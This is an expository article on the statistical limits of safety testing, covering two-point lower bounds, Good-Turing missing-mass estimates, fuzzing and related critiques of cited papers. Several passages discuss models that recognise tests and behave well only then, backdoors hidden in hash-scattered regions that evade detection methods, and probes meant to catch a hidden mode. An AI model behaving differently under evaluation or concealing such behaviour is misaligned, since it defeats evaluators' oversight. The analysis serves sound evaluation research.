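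*Le Cam's two-point method* uses this distance to limit how accurate a tester can be under any rule for reaching a verdict. A fair coin decides which of the two systems the tester gets. The tester answers "unsafe" after certain records and "safe" after all others. If the safe system produces an "unsafe" answer with probability a and the unsafe system does so with probability b, the chance of a wrong answer is ½a + ½(1 − b), or ½ − ½(b − a). Since b − a can't exceed the total variation distance d, the chance of a wrong answer is at least ½(1 − d). In the example this minimum is 45 percent, while a tester who runs no tests and guesses is wrong 50 percent of the time.

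Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint from Johns Hopkins University, applies the method to a tester who draws n inputs from the test distribution and estimates how much harm the system will do in use. The hidden region has probability p_Q in testing and p_P in use. (These symbols stood for failure rates earlier. The two meanings coincide if the system fails everywhere in the region and nowhere else.) Every output has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average loss inside the region and outside it. Srivastava proves that, however the tester calculates the estimate, its expected error for at least one of the two systems is at least

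(p_P × L / 4)(1 − p_Q)^n.

We can prove this by imagining both systems run on the same n inputs with the same random draws. Their records can differ only if an input lands in the hidden region, and with probability (1 − p_Q)^n none does. The total variation distance between the records is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p_Q)^n. By Le Cam's argument, a tester who must say which system produced a record is wrong with probability at least (1 − p_Q)^n / 2.

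Any estimate of the average loss in use implies a guess about which of the two systems was tested. The two systems' average losses differ by p_P × L, and the side of the midpoint on which the estimate falls determines the guess. An estimate on the wrong side is off by at least half the gap, p_P × L / 2. Multiplying this by the probability of being on the wrong side gives the formula, which is a lower bound on the average error over the two systems. The error for the worse of them must be at least as large as that average.

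Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tests, each with a one in 10,000 chance of falling in the region, while half of actual use falls there, and L is 1. The true failure rates of the two systems are then 0 and 50 percent, and the expected error is at least 11 percentage points.

The bound could be twice as high. When both systems produce the same record, the tester gives the same estimate for both, and its distances from the two true values add up to at least p_P × L. The average error is therefore at least (p_P × L / 2)(1 − p_Q)^n, which is about 23 percentage points in the example. Someone who ran no tests and always answered "25 percent" would be wrong by 25 points, so the 1,000 tests reduce the worst-case error by at most two and a half points.

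More tests help once n is large compared with 1/p_Q. Srivastava's bound falls to 4.6 points with 10,000 tests and to 0.6 with 30,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests have a 95 percent chance of hitting the region at least once. However, the proof considers only two systems, so a single failure is enough to identify which one the tester has. A real tester who found the region would still have to find out how often users enter it.

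Srivastava gives two everyday examples of a region that is rare in testing but common in use. A developer may test a driverless car on data with very little snow and sell it to someone who lives where it snows all winter. A chatbot may face few abusive prompts in testing but many from some of its users. A model that can recognise tests and behaves well only during them would be a more extreme case. If it never mistakes a test for real use, p_Q is zero and n drops out of the formula, so more tests of the same kind do not help.

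The error is this large only because testing and use differ. If the hidden region has the same probability p in both, the bound becomes (p × L / 4)(1 − p)^n. This is highest when p is about 1/n, where it is about 0.09/n, or less than a hundredth of a percentage point for 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3 percent, so the two-system argument does not weaken what random sampling from real use can establish.

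The theorem also assumes that the unsafe system behaves exactly like the safe one outside the hidden region. A real model's hidden behaviour might leave signs in its other answers, which would help the tester. But a model that misbehaves only some of the time within the region is harder to catch. If it misbehaves one time in ten, each test exposes it with probability p_Q/10. Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain such regions.

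### When the tester chooses each input

A tester who suspects that a car can't cope with snow does not have to wait for snow to turn up in a random sample, but can take the car to where it is snowing. To defeat an adaptive tester, the hidden region has to lie where nobody would think to look. Srivastava achieves this by scattering it over the whole input space. A hash function, which is a formula that gives each input a random-looking number, puts each input in the region with probability p and makes the results for any n inputs independent of each other. Whatever the tester has seen so far, the next new input then lies in the region with probability p. The chance that n tests find the region is therefore at most np, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

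(p × L / 4)(1 − np).

With the same numbers (1,000 tests, a region of one in 10,000 and L = 1), the bound is about 0.002 percentage points, some 5,000 times less than the 11 points for the tester who sampled from a fixed distribution. It is this weak because a region scattered at random makes up about the same share of actual use as of everything else. Tests can easily miss a region with a probability of one in 10,000, but missing it changes the estimate by only one in 10,000.

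The bound shows that, in the worst case, even a clever choice of inputs can't bring the error far below 1/n, and random sampling from real use already puts the failure rate below 3/n after a run with no failures. The bound doesn't show that adaptive testing is hopeless, because no choice of p makes it larger than L/(16n). A region can be both hard to find and common in use if the users know something that the tester doesn't, such as a password. Srivastava has a separate theorem, based on cryptography, for that case.

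The adaptive theorem holds only if use is spread over many inputs, a condition Srivastava does not state. If every user sent the same prompt, a tester who knew this could try that prompt and see whether the system's answer was harmful. With a fully random region, the bound still holds if the n tested inputs together make up no more than half of actual use. At least half of the original harm then remains to be found, and the unused factor of two in the proof makes up for the rest.

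### Telling no failures from a thousand

The results so far concern averages. Wu and colleagues prove a much stronger limit for a tester who wants to know, exactly or approximately, how many inputs a system fails on. They model the system as a *Boolean circuit*, a network of logic gates that turns a string of b bits into a single bit, so there are 2^b possible inputs. An output of 1 means that the system fails on the given input.

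The tester can use randomness and the results of earlier tests to choose T inputs, and must then estimate the number of failing inputs to within M. Wu and colleagues show that if T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of 2^b, no method succeeds with probability two thirds on every circuit. This holds even if the tester knows that the circuit is small, with a number of gates at most proportional to b.

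The proof treats each input as a whole number between 0 and 2^b − 1. A coin toss decides between a circuit that never fails and one that fails on a randomly placed interval of 2M + 1 consecutive numbers. By Yao's principle, it is enough to consider testers that make no random choices. As long as every input passes, such a tester works through a fixed list of at most T inputs. Each input lies inside at most 2M + 1 of the nearly 2^b possible intervals, so the list includes an input from the failing circuit's interval with a probability of at most about a quarter. The failing circuit therefore passes every test with a probability of at least about three quarters.

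When every test passes, the tester must still report a number of failures. If that number is M or less, it is too low by more than M for the circuit with 2M + 1 failures. If it is greater than M, it is too high by more than M for the circuit with none. The tester is therefore wrong with probability at least ½ × ¾ = 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 that the requirement allows.

A circuit with 40-bit inputs has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. If M is 500, the theorem applies to any tester that makes up to 274 million queries. Such a tester cannot reliably tell a circuit that never fails from one that fails on 1,001 inputs. The two ends of the interval of failing inputs take only 80 bits to write down, so the tester gets over three million answers for each of those bits. These answers are not enough because nearly all of them are passes, and nearly all the circuits in question would have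 given the same ones.

(A computer that runs a billion tests a second could try all the 40-bit inputs in about 18 minutes. With 100-bit inputs, the theorem applies up to about 3 × 10^26 queries, ten times as many as that computer could run in a billion years.)

The failures form an interval because a small circuit can check whether an input lies in an interval by comparing it with the two endpoints. If the failing inputs were scattered without any pattern, a circuit might need an enormous number of gates to list them, and a tester who knew that the circuit was small could rule out such failures. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but do not prove them. A simple neural network can perform the same check with three artificial neurons. One adds up the input bits with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, and switches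 on when the total reaches the lower end of the interval. Another does the same for the upper end, and a third combines the two. This does not show whether ordinary training would ever produce such a network.

A circuit that fails on 1,001 out of 1.1 trillion inputs has a failure rate of about one in 1.1 billion if all inputs are equally likely. A tester who drew 274 million inputs at random and saw no failure could conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below about one in 90 million. That conclusion would be correct for both circuits. The theorem therefore rules out certifying that a circuit is exactly correct, but testers can still estimate its average failure rate. The estimate applies in use only if all inputs are equally likely there too, because the circuit would fail every time for someone who worked only with numbers inside the interval.

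### Predicting which inputs fail

A developer may also want to predict which inputs will cause failures so that it can block them. This is a learning problem whose examples are the tested inputs and their results. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the learner sees randomly drawn examples and, whatever the distribution of the inputs, must have a probability of at least 1 − alpha of finding a prediction rule with an error rate of at most ε.

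The number of examples needed depends on how varied the possible systems are. The usual measure of this variety is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which every combination of passes and failures is possible. For example, if the inputs are points in a plane and a straight line always separates the passes from the failures, the VC dimension is 3. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that if the VC dimension is d + 1, with d at least 1, every learner needs at least d/(32ε) examples when ε is at most 1/8 and alpha is at most 1%.

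Their proof extends the two-system argument to 2^d systems. It uses d + 1 inputs on which every combination of results is possible. One input is common, with probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d share the remaining 8ε equally. Among d/(32ε) examples, these rare inputs turn up d/4 times in total on average, so the learner usually sees no more than half of them. For each rare input the learner hasn't seen, half of the systems that fit all the examples pass and half fail, so any prediction about that input is wrong for half of those systems.

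When at least d/2 rare inputs are unseen, the learner gets at least d/4 of them wrong on average. Each rare input has probability 8ε/d, so the expected error rate is at least 2ε, twice what the developer allowed. The error rate is never higher than 8ε, because the learner can always get the common input right. The average can therefore reach 2ε only if the error rate exceeds ε more than one time in seven. Multiplying this by the probability that the learner has seen at most half of the rare inputs gives a chance of failure above one percent.

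If d is 10,000 and the developer wants an error rate of one percent, the learner needs at least 31,250 examples. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) later improved the constant by a factor of 8/3, which raises this minimum to about 83,000. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues note that the known upper bound exceeds the lower one by at most a factor of about ln(1/ε), apart from constants, so the true requirement can't be much higher. They also show that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to ln(1/alpha)/ε. This part of the bound does not depend on the VC dimension and has the same form as the rule of three.

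Measuring how often a system fails takes far fewer tests than learning to predict where it fails. About 300 tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one percent, whatever the VC dimension. The rule "this system never fails" then already predicts the system's behaviour with an error rate below one percent. The PAC bound matters for systems that fail more often than ε, if the developer wants a filter that catches the failures.

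### Testing a training method

Developers also make claims about their methods, for example that a certain kind of safety training produces models that rarely give harmful answers. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish how well a particular trained model performs from how well the training algorithm performs on average over all the models it could produce from different training data. People often treat these as the same question. A set of held-out examples is enough to estimate the model's performance, but estimating the algorithm's average performance takes far more data.

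Luo and Barber consider a tester who has N data points and wants to know how an algorithm performs when it trains on k of them. The tester may run the algorithm any number of times, on any selection of the data or even on invented data, but can't read its code. The tester wants to certify that the algorithm's average error rate is below a threshold τ, and accepts a chance of at most alpha of certifying an algorithm that does not meet it. If the worst possible model is always wrong, Luo and Barber's theorem implies that even a perfect algorithm passes such a test with a probability of at most about

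alpha / (1 − τ)^(N/k).

A version of the two-system argument explains this formula. Suppose the perfect algorithm has a twin that works in the same way unless its training data contain an example of some rare type, in which case it produces a model that is always wrong. If this type makes up a share q of the twin's data, the twin trains successfully with probability (1 − q)^k. Choose q so that this equals 1 − τ. The twin's average error rate is then τ, so the tester may certify it with a probability of at most alpha. But with probability (1 − q)^N, which is (1 − τ)^(N/k), none of the N data points is of the rare type, and the twin looks just like the perfect algorithm. The perfect algorithm's chance of passing, multiplied by this probability, therefore can't exceed alpha. (Inventing data doesn't help, because there are infinitely many possible data points and the rare type can be one that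 the tester never thinks of.)

For a threshold of one percent and an alpha of 0.05, a perfect algorithm is certain to pass only if N is at least about 300 times k. About 300 is also the number of clean tests needed to show that one model's failure rate is below one percent, so in effect each complete training run on fresh data counts as a single test. Luo and Barber show that a simple procedure comes close to the limit. It splits the data into batches of k + 1, trains a new model on k data points from each batch, and tests it on the one left over. Reusing the data in more sophisticated ways, such as cross-validation, can't do much better without further assumptions.

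They also give an example with two equally common labels, where the tester only wants to show that an algorithm does better than chance. With just one data point more than a single training run needs, even a perfect algorithm passes only about 2 × alpha, or 10 percent, of the time. Five held-out examples would be enough to show the same for one trained model, because a model that guesses gets all five right only about 3 percent of the time.

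Luo and Barber prove that the same limit applies even to stable algorithms, meaning those whose results hardly change when one training example is missing. The exception is algorithms so stable that all the models they produce have nearly the same error rate, so testing one model is as good as testing them all. Otherwise, a company that has trained one large model and tested it thoroughly has good evidence about that model but very little about the next one that the same method will produce.

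### What defeats the argument

The two-system argument fails if the tester can rule out the unsafe twin in advance. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with *parity functions*. A parity function returns whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Suppose the tester knows that a system computes some parity function but not whether it is the right one. If it is the wrong one, there is a bit that either it or the right function uses, but not both. Flipping this bit changes the output of only one of the functions, so for any two inputs that differ only in this bit, the functions agree on one and disagree on the other. The wrong function therefore errs on exactly half of all inputs, and the chance that ten random tests all fail to reveal an error is only about one in a thousand.

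There are 2^40 parity functions of 40 bits and almost exactly as many places to put an interval of 1,001 failures, so the number of possible systems is about the same in both cases. Yet ten tests are enough for the parity functions, while 274 million are too few for the intervals, because two parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, whereas a circuit with an interval of failures and one without disagree on about one in a billion.

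The tester has to learn from another source that the system computes a parity function, because a system that computes the right parity everywhere except in a small hidden interval would almost certainly pass the same tests. The same difficulty affects methods for finding *backdoors*, hidden behaviours deliberately planted in a model. Srivastava lists several such methods and the assumption behind each. One looks for a separate cluster of suspicious inputs in the network's internal activity, and another changes inputs slightly to see whether the hidden behaviour disappears. Each can work if the backdoor has the pattern it looks for, but a region scattered by a hash function has neither pattern.

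White-box testing can remove the problem when the system is simple enough to understand. Anyone who could read the circuit with the hidden interval would find the two numbers at its ends and subtract one from the other, without running any tests. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, so researchers instead use *probes*, small programs meant to detect a particular state from the network's internal activity. Srivastava considers a probe that reports, for each input, whether the model is in its hidden mode. The probe's quality γ is its sensitivity (the share of hidden-mode inputs that it flags) plus its specificity (the share of other inputs that it does not flag) minus one. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and one that flags inputs at random has a γ of 0.

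According to Srivastava's theorem, a tester with such a probe can estimate the average loss in use to within an error e, with confidence 1 − alpha, from

18/(γ²e²) × ln(12/alpha)

inputs drawn from the deployment distribution and the same number drawn from the test distribution. The size of the hidden region doesn't appear in the formula, which is why Srivastava presents probes as a way around the limits of black-box testing. If the probe's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, γ is 0.8, and an estimate to within five percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes about 62,000 inputs of each kind.

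However, a tester who has inputs from the deployment distribution doesn't need the probe for this purpose. Running the system on about 740 of those inputs and averaging the losses gives the same accuracy, by a standard inequality that Srivastava's proof also uses. The black-box testers in the earlier theorems did badly because they had no such inputs, so the comparison shows the value of a sample from actual use rather than the value of probes.

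The proof also contains a mistake that matters whenever the probe is imperfect. The method estimates the average loss inside and outside the hidden region from the inputs that the probe flags and those it doesn't, and then corrects for the probe's errors. The correction ignores the difference in size between these two groups. If the same probe is used on a system that always fails inside the region and never outside it, and the region makes up 10 percent of both testing and use, the true failure rate is 10 percent. But as the number of inputs grows, the estimate settles at 1.2 percent. Weighting the groups by their size fixes the correction, but there is no proof that the sample-size formula holds for the repaired version.

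When the hidden region is rare in testing, the test inputs also contain too few examples of it. If each test input has a one in 10,000 chance of coming from the region, about six of the 62,000 do, and the probe wrongly flags about 6,200 others. A probe could still be useful, for example by flagging suspicious inputs for a person to examine. But its sensitivity, like a judge's, is hard to measure after a clean run.

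## Estimating the probability of what has not been seen

Testers can estimate how much of the input space in use is still unexplored from how often their tests turn up new kinds of input. Much of it is unexplored if every second test brings something new, and little of it is if the last few thousand tests brought nothing new.

To estimate the probability of what has not been seen, a tester sorts the inputs, or the system's behaviour on them, into classes. The *missing mass* is the total probability of all classes that have not appeared in the sample. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the missing mass is the share of tests whose class appeared exactly once. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 conversations from a chatbot's actual use, sorts them by subject and finds no failures. If 40 subjects appear exactly once, the estimated missing mass is 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent.

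### Where the estimate comes from

Alan Turing developed the Good-Turing method during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000) that the key included a three-letter sequence the operator picked from a book, and that operators tended to pick entries someone had used before, for instance at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next sequence had already been used. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

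We can treat each of the n tests in turn as if it came after the other n − 1. Its class would then be new if none of the others belonged to it, which happens exactly when the class appears once in the whole sample. The share of tests whose class appears only once therefore estimates the chance that the next test will belong to a new class.

To check this, take a class with probability q. It appears exactly once in n independent tests with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Summing over all classes and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

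Σ q(1 − q)^(n−1).

The class is absent from all n tests with probability (1 − q)^n, so the expected missing mass is

Σ q(1 − q)^n.

The estimate is slightly too high on average because it describes the missing mass after n − 1 tests rather than n. The difference between the two sums is Σ q²(1 − q)^(n−1), which equals 1/n times the expected total probability of the classes seen exactly once. That total is at most 1, so the average excess is at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 tests. In the example the excess is far smaller, because the same method estimates the total probability of the classes seen once as 2 × 25/10,000, or half a percent.

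Prompts rarely repeat word for word, and sorting them into subjects takes judgement. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate to inputs whose distances from each other can be measured. An input counts as new if it lies further than a chosen distance from every earlier one, and the estimated probability of a new input is the share of tests that lie further than that from every other test.

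### How far off the estimate can be

Chance affects both the number of classes seen once and the missing mass itself. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, calculate the average squared gap between the estimate and the true value. If a sample is expected to contain s classes seen once and d classes seen twice, the average squared gap is close to

(1/n) × [2d/n + (s/n)(1 − s/n)].

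With s = 40 and d = 25, the square root of this is about 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate of 0.4 percent is typically off by about a quarter of its value.

Before counting any classes, a tester can rely only on the worst case over all distributions. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for large n the estimate's worst average squared error lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 10,000 tests, that means a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate in the example. But the distribution that gives the 0.608 figure has about 11,700 equally likely classes. After 10,000 tests, about 43 percent of the probability would still belong to unseen classes. More than 4,000 classes would have appeared exactly once, so a tester who counts only 40 such classes is clearly not facing that distribution.

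In the worst case, no other estimator can do much better. Suppose one class makes up at least half of use, and the rest is spread over so many classes that none of them appears twice. Then the missing mass is almost exactly the share of use outside the common class. Estimating it is like estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses, and no estimator has an average squared error below about 0.25/n for every coin. With 10,000 tests, this is a typical error of half a percentage point.

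A typical error is not a confidence bound. For that, McAllester and Schapire prove that, whatever the distribution, the missing mass exceeds the estimate by more than

(2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/alpha)/n)

with probability at most alpha. For 10,000 tests and 95 percent confidence, this margin is 9.2 percentage points, so the upper bound in the example is 9.6 percent. Bringing the margin down to 0.4 points would take about 5.3 million tests. The margin is so wide partly because the proof bounds the contributions of common and rare classes separately and adds the margins together. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, derives a newer upper bound and describes it as sharp.

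A tester who can run more tests has a simpler way to get a tight bound. Once the first 10,000 tests are finished, the set of classes they missed is fixed, and each new test either lands in that set or doesn't. If 40 of another 10,000 tests land in it, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper limit of about 0.52 percent, at 95 percent confidence, on the total probability of the classes that the first batch missed. The same limit holds for the classes that both batches missed.

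### Very small missing masses

An error of 0.1 percentage points is minor if the missing mass (the share of use that testing has not explored) is 10 percent, but it is ten times the missing mass if that is 0.01 percent. For rare dangers, a tester would prefer an estimate that is accurate in relative terms, say within ten percent of the true value, however small. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator can achieve this for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

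The proof is another case of two systems with the same test record. It starts from classes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and splits each class after the first into a pair, with a quarter of the class's probability in one member and three quarters in the other. Consider two distributions that differ only in which member of a certain pair is larger. Suppose the sample contains every class up to and including the first member of that pair, and nothing beyond it. The sample looks the same under both distributions, but the missing mass is 7/5 as large under one as under the other. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least a sixth of the true value for one of them.

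Such a sample occurs with a probability of at least two in 10,000. Pairs further down the list take larger samples to reach, but this minimum does not shrink for them. Mossel and Ohannessian choose the worse arrangement for each pair in turn to build a single distribution on which a given estimator keeps failing as the sample grows.

The relative error of the Good-Turing estimate depends on how quickly class probabilities fall. In the proof's distribution, each class is half as likely as the one before, and only about 1.4 classes on average appear exactly once, no matter how many tests the tester runs. A count that small can't give a precise estimate in relative terms. If probabilities fall more slowly, as in a power law, the number of classes seen once keeps growing and the relative error shrinks. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also concludes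 that the method needs some assumption about the distribution. In practice, the estimate is least reliable in relative terms when it is near zero, and so most reassuring, because it then usually rests on very few classes seen exactly once.

### Predicting how many new classes will appear

A developer might also ask how many new kinds of input will turn up after release. The question has a well-known precedent in biology. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on up to 6 species caught 15 times. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce an answer based on the later work of Good and Toulmin, which alternately adds and subtracts the numbers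 in Corbet's table:

118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

To see why this works, suppose a class appears λ times on average in n tests. It is absent so far with probability e^(−λ), and it appears at least once in the next tn tests with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). Multiplying these and expanding the second as a series gives

e^(−λ) × (tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …).

The probability that a class appears exactly i times in the first n tests is e^(−λ)λ^i/i!. Summed over classes, this is the expected number of classes seen i times, which the observed number estimates. The forecast is therefore t times the number of classes seen once, minus t² times the number seen twice, plus t³ times the number seen three times, and so on. For a single further test, t is 1/n and the first term is the Good-Turing estimate.

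The forecast works well as long as the new sample is no larger than the old one. Beyond that, t exceeds 1 and its powers grow so quickly that the forecast becomes unreliable. If Corbet had planned to go back for four years instead of two, t would be 2, and the last number in his table alone would contribute 2^15 × 6, or 196,608 species. Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, so that positive and negative errors largely cancel. They prove that this gives accurate forecasts up to a t proportional to the logarithm of n, and that no method can extend this range by more than a constant factor and still be accurate for every distribution. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) later established, up to logarithmic factors, the best accuracy possible at any fixed t above 1.

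Because of the logarithm, forecasting twice as far ahead requires squaring the number of tests, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. A chatbot that handles a billion requests a day gets 100,000 times as many inputs daily as the tester in the example sampled. Without further assumptions, the developer can't use those 10,000 tests to predict how many new subjects a day of requests will bring. The developer also can't determine the total number of classes from them, since any number of classes could share a negligible amount of probability.

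### Fuzzing

These methods entered software testing through *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes and security holes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares fuzzing to a survey of insects in a rain forest. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species is what the tested program does with it, such as the path it takes through the code. Böhme uses Good-Turing to estimate the discovery probability, which is the probability that the next input belongs to a new species.

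Google's fuzzing service was generating some 10 trillion inputs a day, but there was no established way to decide when a program had been fuzzed enough. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme set neither an amount of fuzzing nor an acceptable residual risk, so the individual researcher decided from experience when to stop.

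The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical behaviour is continuous, whereas a program can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme argues that extrapolation is still possible for software, because the species estimators don't assume continuity and need only repeated sampling from the same distribution. Anyone can write a program with a branch that almost no input reaches, though Böhme argues that typical programs don't look like that. Even for such a program, the estimate of the discovery probability can be right, because the branch adds almost nothing to the missing mass.

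A failing input may belong to a species that the fuzzer has already seen, so Böhme counts failing inputs as species of their own. If no failure has appeared, every failing input then belongs to the missing mass. The missing mass may also include inputs that do not fail, so Böhme concludes that the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the probability that the next input fails.

This is true only on average over all possible test runs, and it can be wrong for the runs without failures. Suppose a program behaves the same way on every input, except that it crashes on one in 20,000. It passes all of 10,000 tests about 61 percent of the time. No species has then appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which is too low. In another 30 percent of runs, the crash appears once and the estimate is one in 10,000, which is too high because no species is still missing. These errors cancel on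 average, but a tester who has seen 10,000 passes has only the estimate of zero.

Many fuzzers also violate the assumption of a fixed distribution. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more. Its next inputs therefore depend on what it has already found, which Böhme calls *adaptive bias*. Suppose a fuzzer generates ten variants of each input that reveals a new species, and most of the variants belong to that same species. Nearly every species will soon appear several times. The number seen exactly once might fall from 40 to 5, and the estimate from 0.4 to 0.05 percent, even if the fuzzer is no closer to finding the species it has missed. A red-teamer who rewords every prompt that gets an unusual reply would distort the count in the same way.

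Böhme tested the estimators with AFL on six security-critical open-source programs, for a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimators' bias was fairly low and fell as the fuzzer generated more inputs. Böhme called this evaluation preliminary and sketched ways to correct the bias. *Estimating residual risk in greybox fuzzing* later examined the problem for fuzzers that, like AFL, learn from the running program. The question was still open in 2025, when *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* proposed a study of how reliably species estimators predict how much code a fuzzer can reach.

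One remedy is to freeze the fuzzer temporarily, draw a batch of inputs from it and apply Good-Turing to that batch alone. The estimate is then valid for the frozen fuzzer. Another is to adapt only the choice between several fixed generators. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes an algorithm that estimates, for each source of items, the probability that the next request will produce something new and interesting, and uses these estimates to choose which source to sample next. Each source keeps its own distribution throughout, so the items drawn from it remain a random sample.

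### Defects that users meet

Even a perfect estimate for a fuzzer applies only to the kind of inputs the fuzzer generates, which may be very unlike what people type. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same formula to reports from beta testers, who use software before its general release, and treats each distinct defect as a class. If s of n reports each concern a defect that nobody else has reported, the paper gives s/n as a "conservative upper bound" on the probability that a user will meet an undiscovered defect.

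The bound is conservative only in the sense already derived, that the estimate is slightly too high on average. Their own simulation shows how little this guarantees. It uses 20 equally common defects and compares s/n with the true missing mass:

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
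| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the supposed upper bound was too low in 47 percent of samples, far more than the 5 percent that a 95 percent confidence bound allows. It exceeds the true value by only 1.6 percentage points on average, while its typical error is about 15 points according to the formula from Rajaraman and colleagues. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error, which a developer needs to get an upper bound.

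The number n counts reports, so it leaves out everyone who met no defect. The ratio s/n therefore estimates the share of future reports that will concern a new defect. If only one session in a hundred leads to a report, the chance of meeting a new defect in a given session is about a hundredth of s/n.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also argue that the estimate covers defects hidden behind other defects, because no more users can reach the second defect than reach the first. This holds if the first defect is still undiscovered, or if the developer releases the software without repairing it. But suppose 30 percent of beta testers hit a crash at sign-in. Many people report it, so it adds nothing to s. Once the developer repairs it, those users get past the sign-in screen, and every one of them may then meet a second defect that nobody could have reported before.

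The method needs automatic records of how many users each defect affects. Public bug archives are unsuitable because most defects appear in them only once, no matter how many people they affect. In an archive with exactly one entry per defect, s equals n and the estimate is 100 percent.

### Blind-spot mass

A single example of a situation is often not enough to train or test a machine learning model. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) therefore count a class as blind if it has fewer than τ examples. The *blind-spot mass* is the total probability of these classes, which equals the missing mass when τ = 1.

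Pal and colleagues calculate the blind-spot mass for two datasets. One consists of 1,674 short recordings from wrist sensors that track the wearer's activity, and the other of 275 hospital admissions, classified by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. With τ = 5, the blind-spot mass is 94.9 percent in both. They conclude that most situations that arise in use are effectively unseen, and that the agreement between such different fields points to a general property of machine learning.

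The paper presents its method as a Good-Turing framework, but its calculations instead take each class's share of the sample as its probability. A class that never appeared then has probability zero, so for τ = 1 the result would be zero for any dataset. For τ = 5, the result is the share of the sample in classes with one to four examples, or about 261 of the 275 admissions. Good-Turing would give the share in classes with one to five examples, which can't be lower, so the 95 percent figure is not an exaggeration for the classes chosen.

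However, the result depends largely on the choice of classes. The wrist recordings cover 12 activities with an average of 140 recordings each, far more than five. The figure reaches 95 percent only when the activities are divided further by the sensor's orientation and the intensity of movement. In a public dataset of the same kind, two such refinements increased the number of classes from 14 to 78. Almost any dataset would approach 100 percent with fine enough classes, so the matching figures are weak evidence of a general law.

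Pal and colleagues also derive what they call a ceiling on accuracy, in which overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy in well-supported and blind classes, weighted by their probabilities. The formula is correct, but it limits overall accuracy only if the model does badly in the blind classes. A model that is right 90 percent of the time in both is right 90 percent of the time overall, even with a blind-spot mass of 95 percent. The blind-spot mass is more useful for showing a developer which situations need more data.

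### Missing mass and failure rate

The 10,000 conversations in the example contained no failures, so by the rule of three, the chatbot's failure rate is at most 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The estimated missing mass, which is the probability that the next conversation concerns a subject no tester has tried, is 0.4 percent. Both figures can be right because the chatbot can answer safely on an untested subject.

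The rule of three is usually better for bounding the average failure rate. Its bound, 3/n, is lower than the Good-Turing estimate whenever more than three classes have appeared exactly once, and it has a stated confidence level. It also covers failures on unseen subjects, because the total failure rate includes them. If the unseen subjects really make up 0.4 percent of use, the chatbot fails in at most about 7.5 percent of all conversations on those subjects combined.

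The failure rate on an individual subject could be much higher. A subject that accounts for one in 10,000 conversations has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the sample, and the chatbot could fail every time it comes up. The missing mass measures how much of actual use falls in settings absent from the sample, where there is no evidence for the claim that "failures are rare in every setting." For each of the 40 subjects tested only once, a pass shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate on that subject is no higher than 95 percent.

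Roos, Grünwald and colleagues use the missing mass to relate a classifier's overall error rate to its error rate on cases not in its training data. The two rates can differ a great deal if most future cases are repeats, but they are almost equal if nearly every future case is new.

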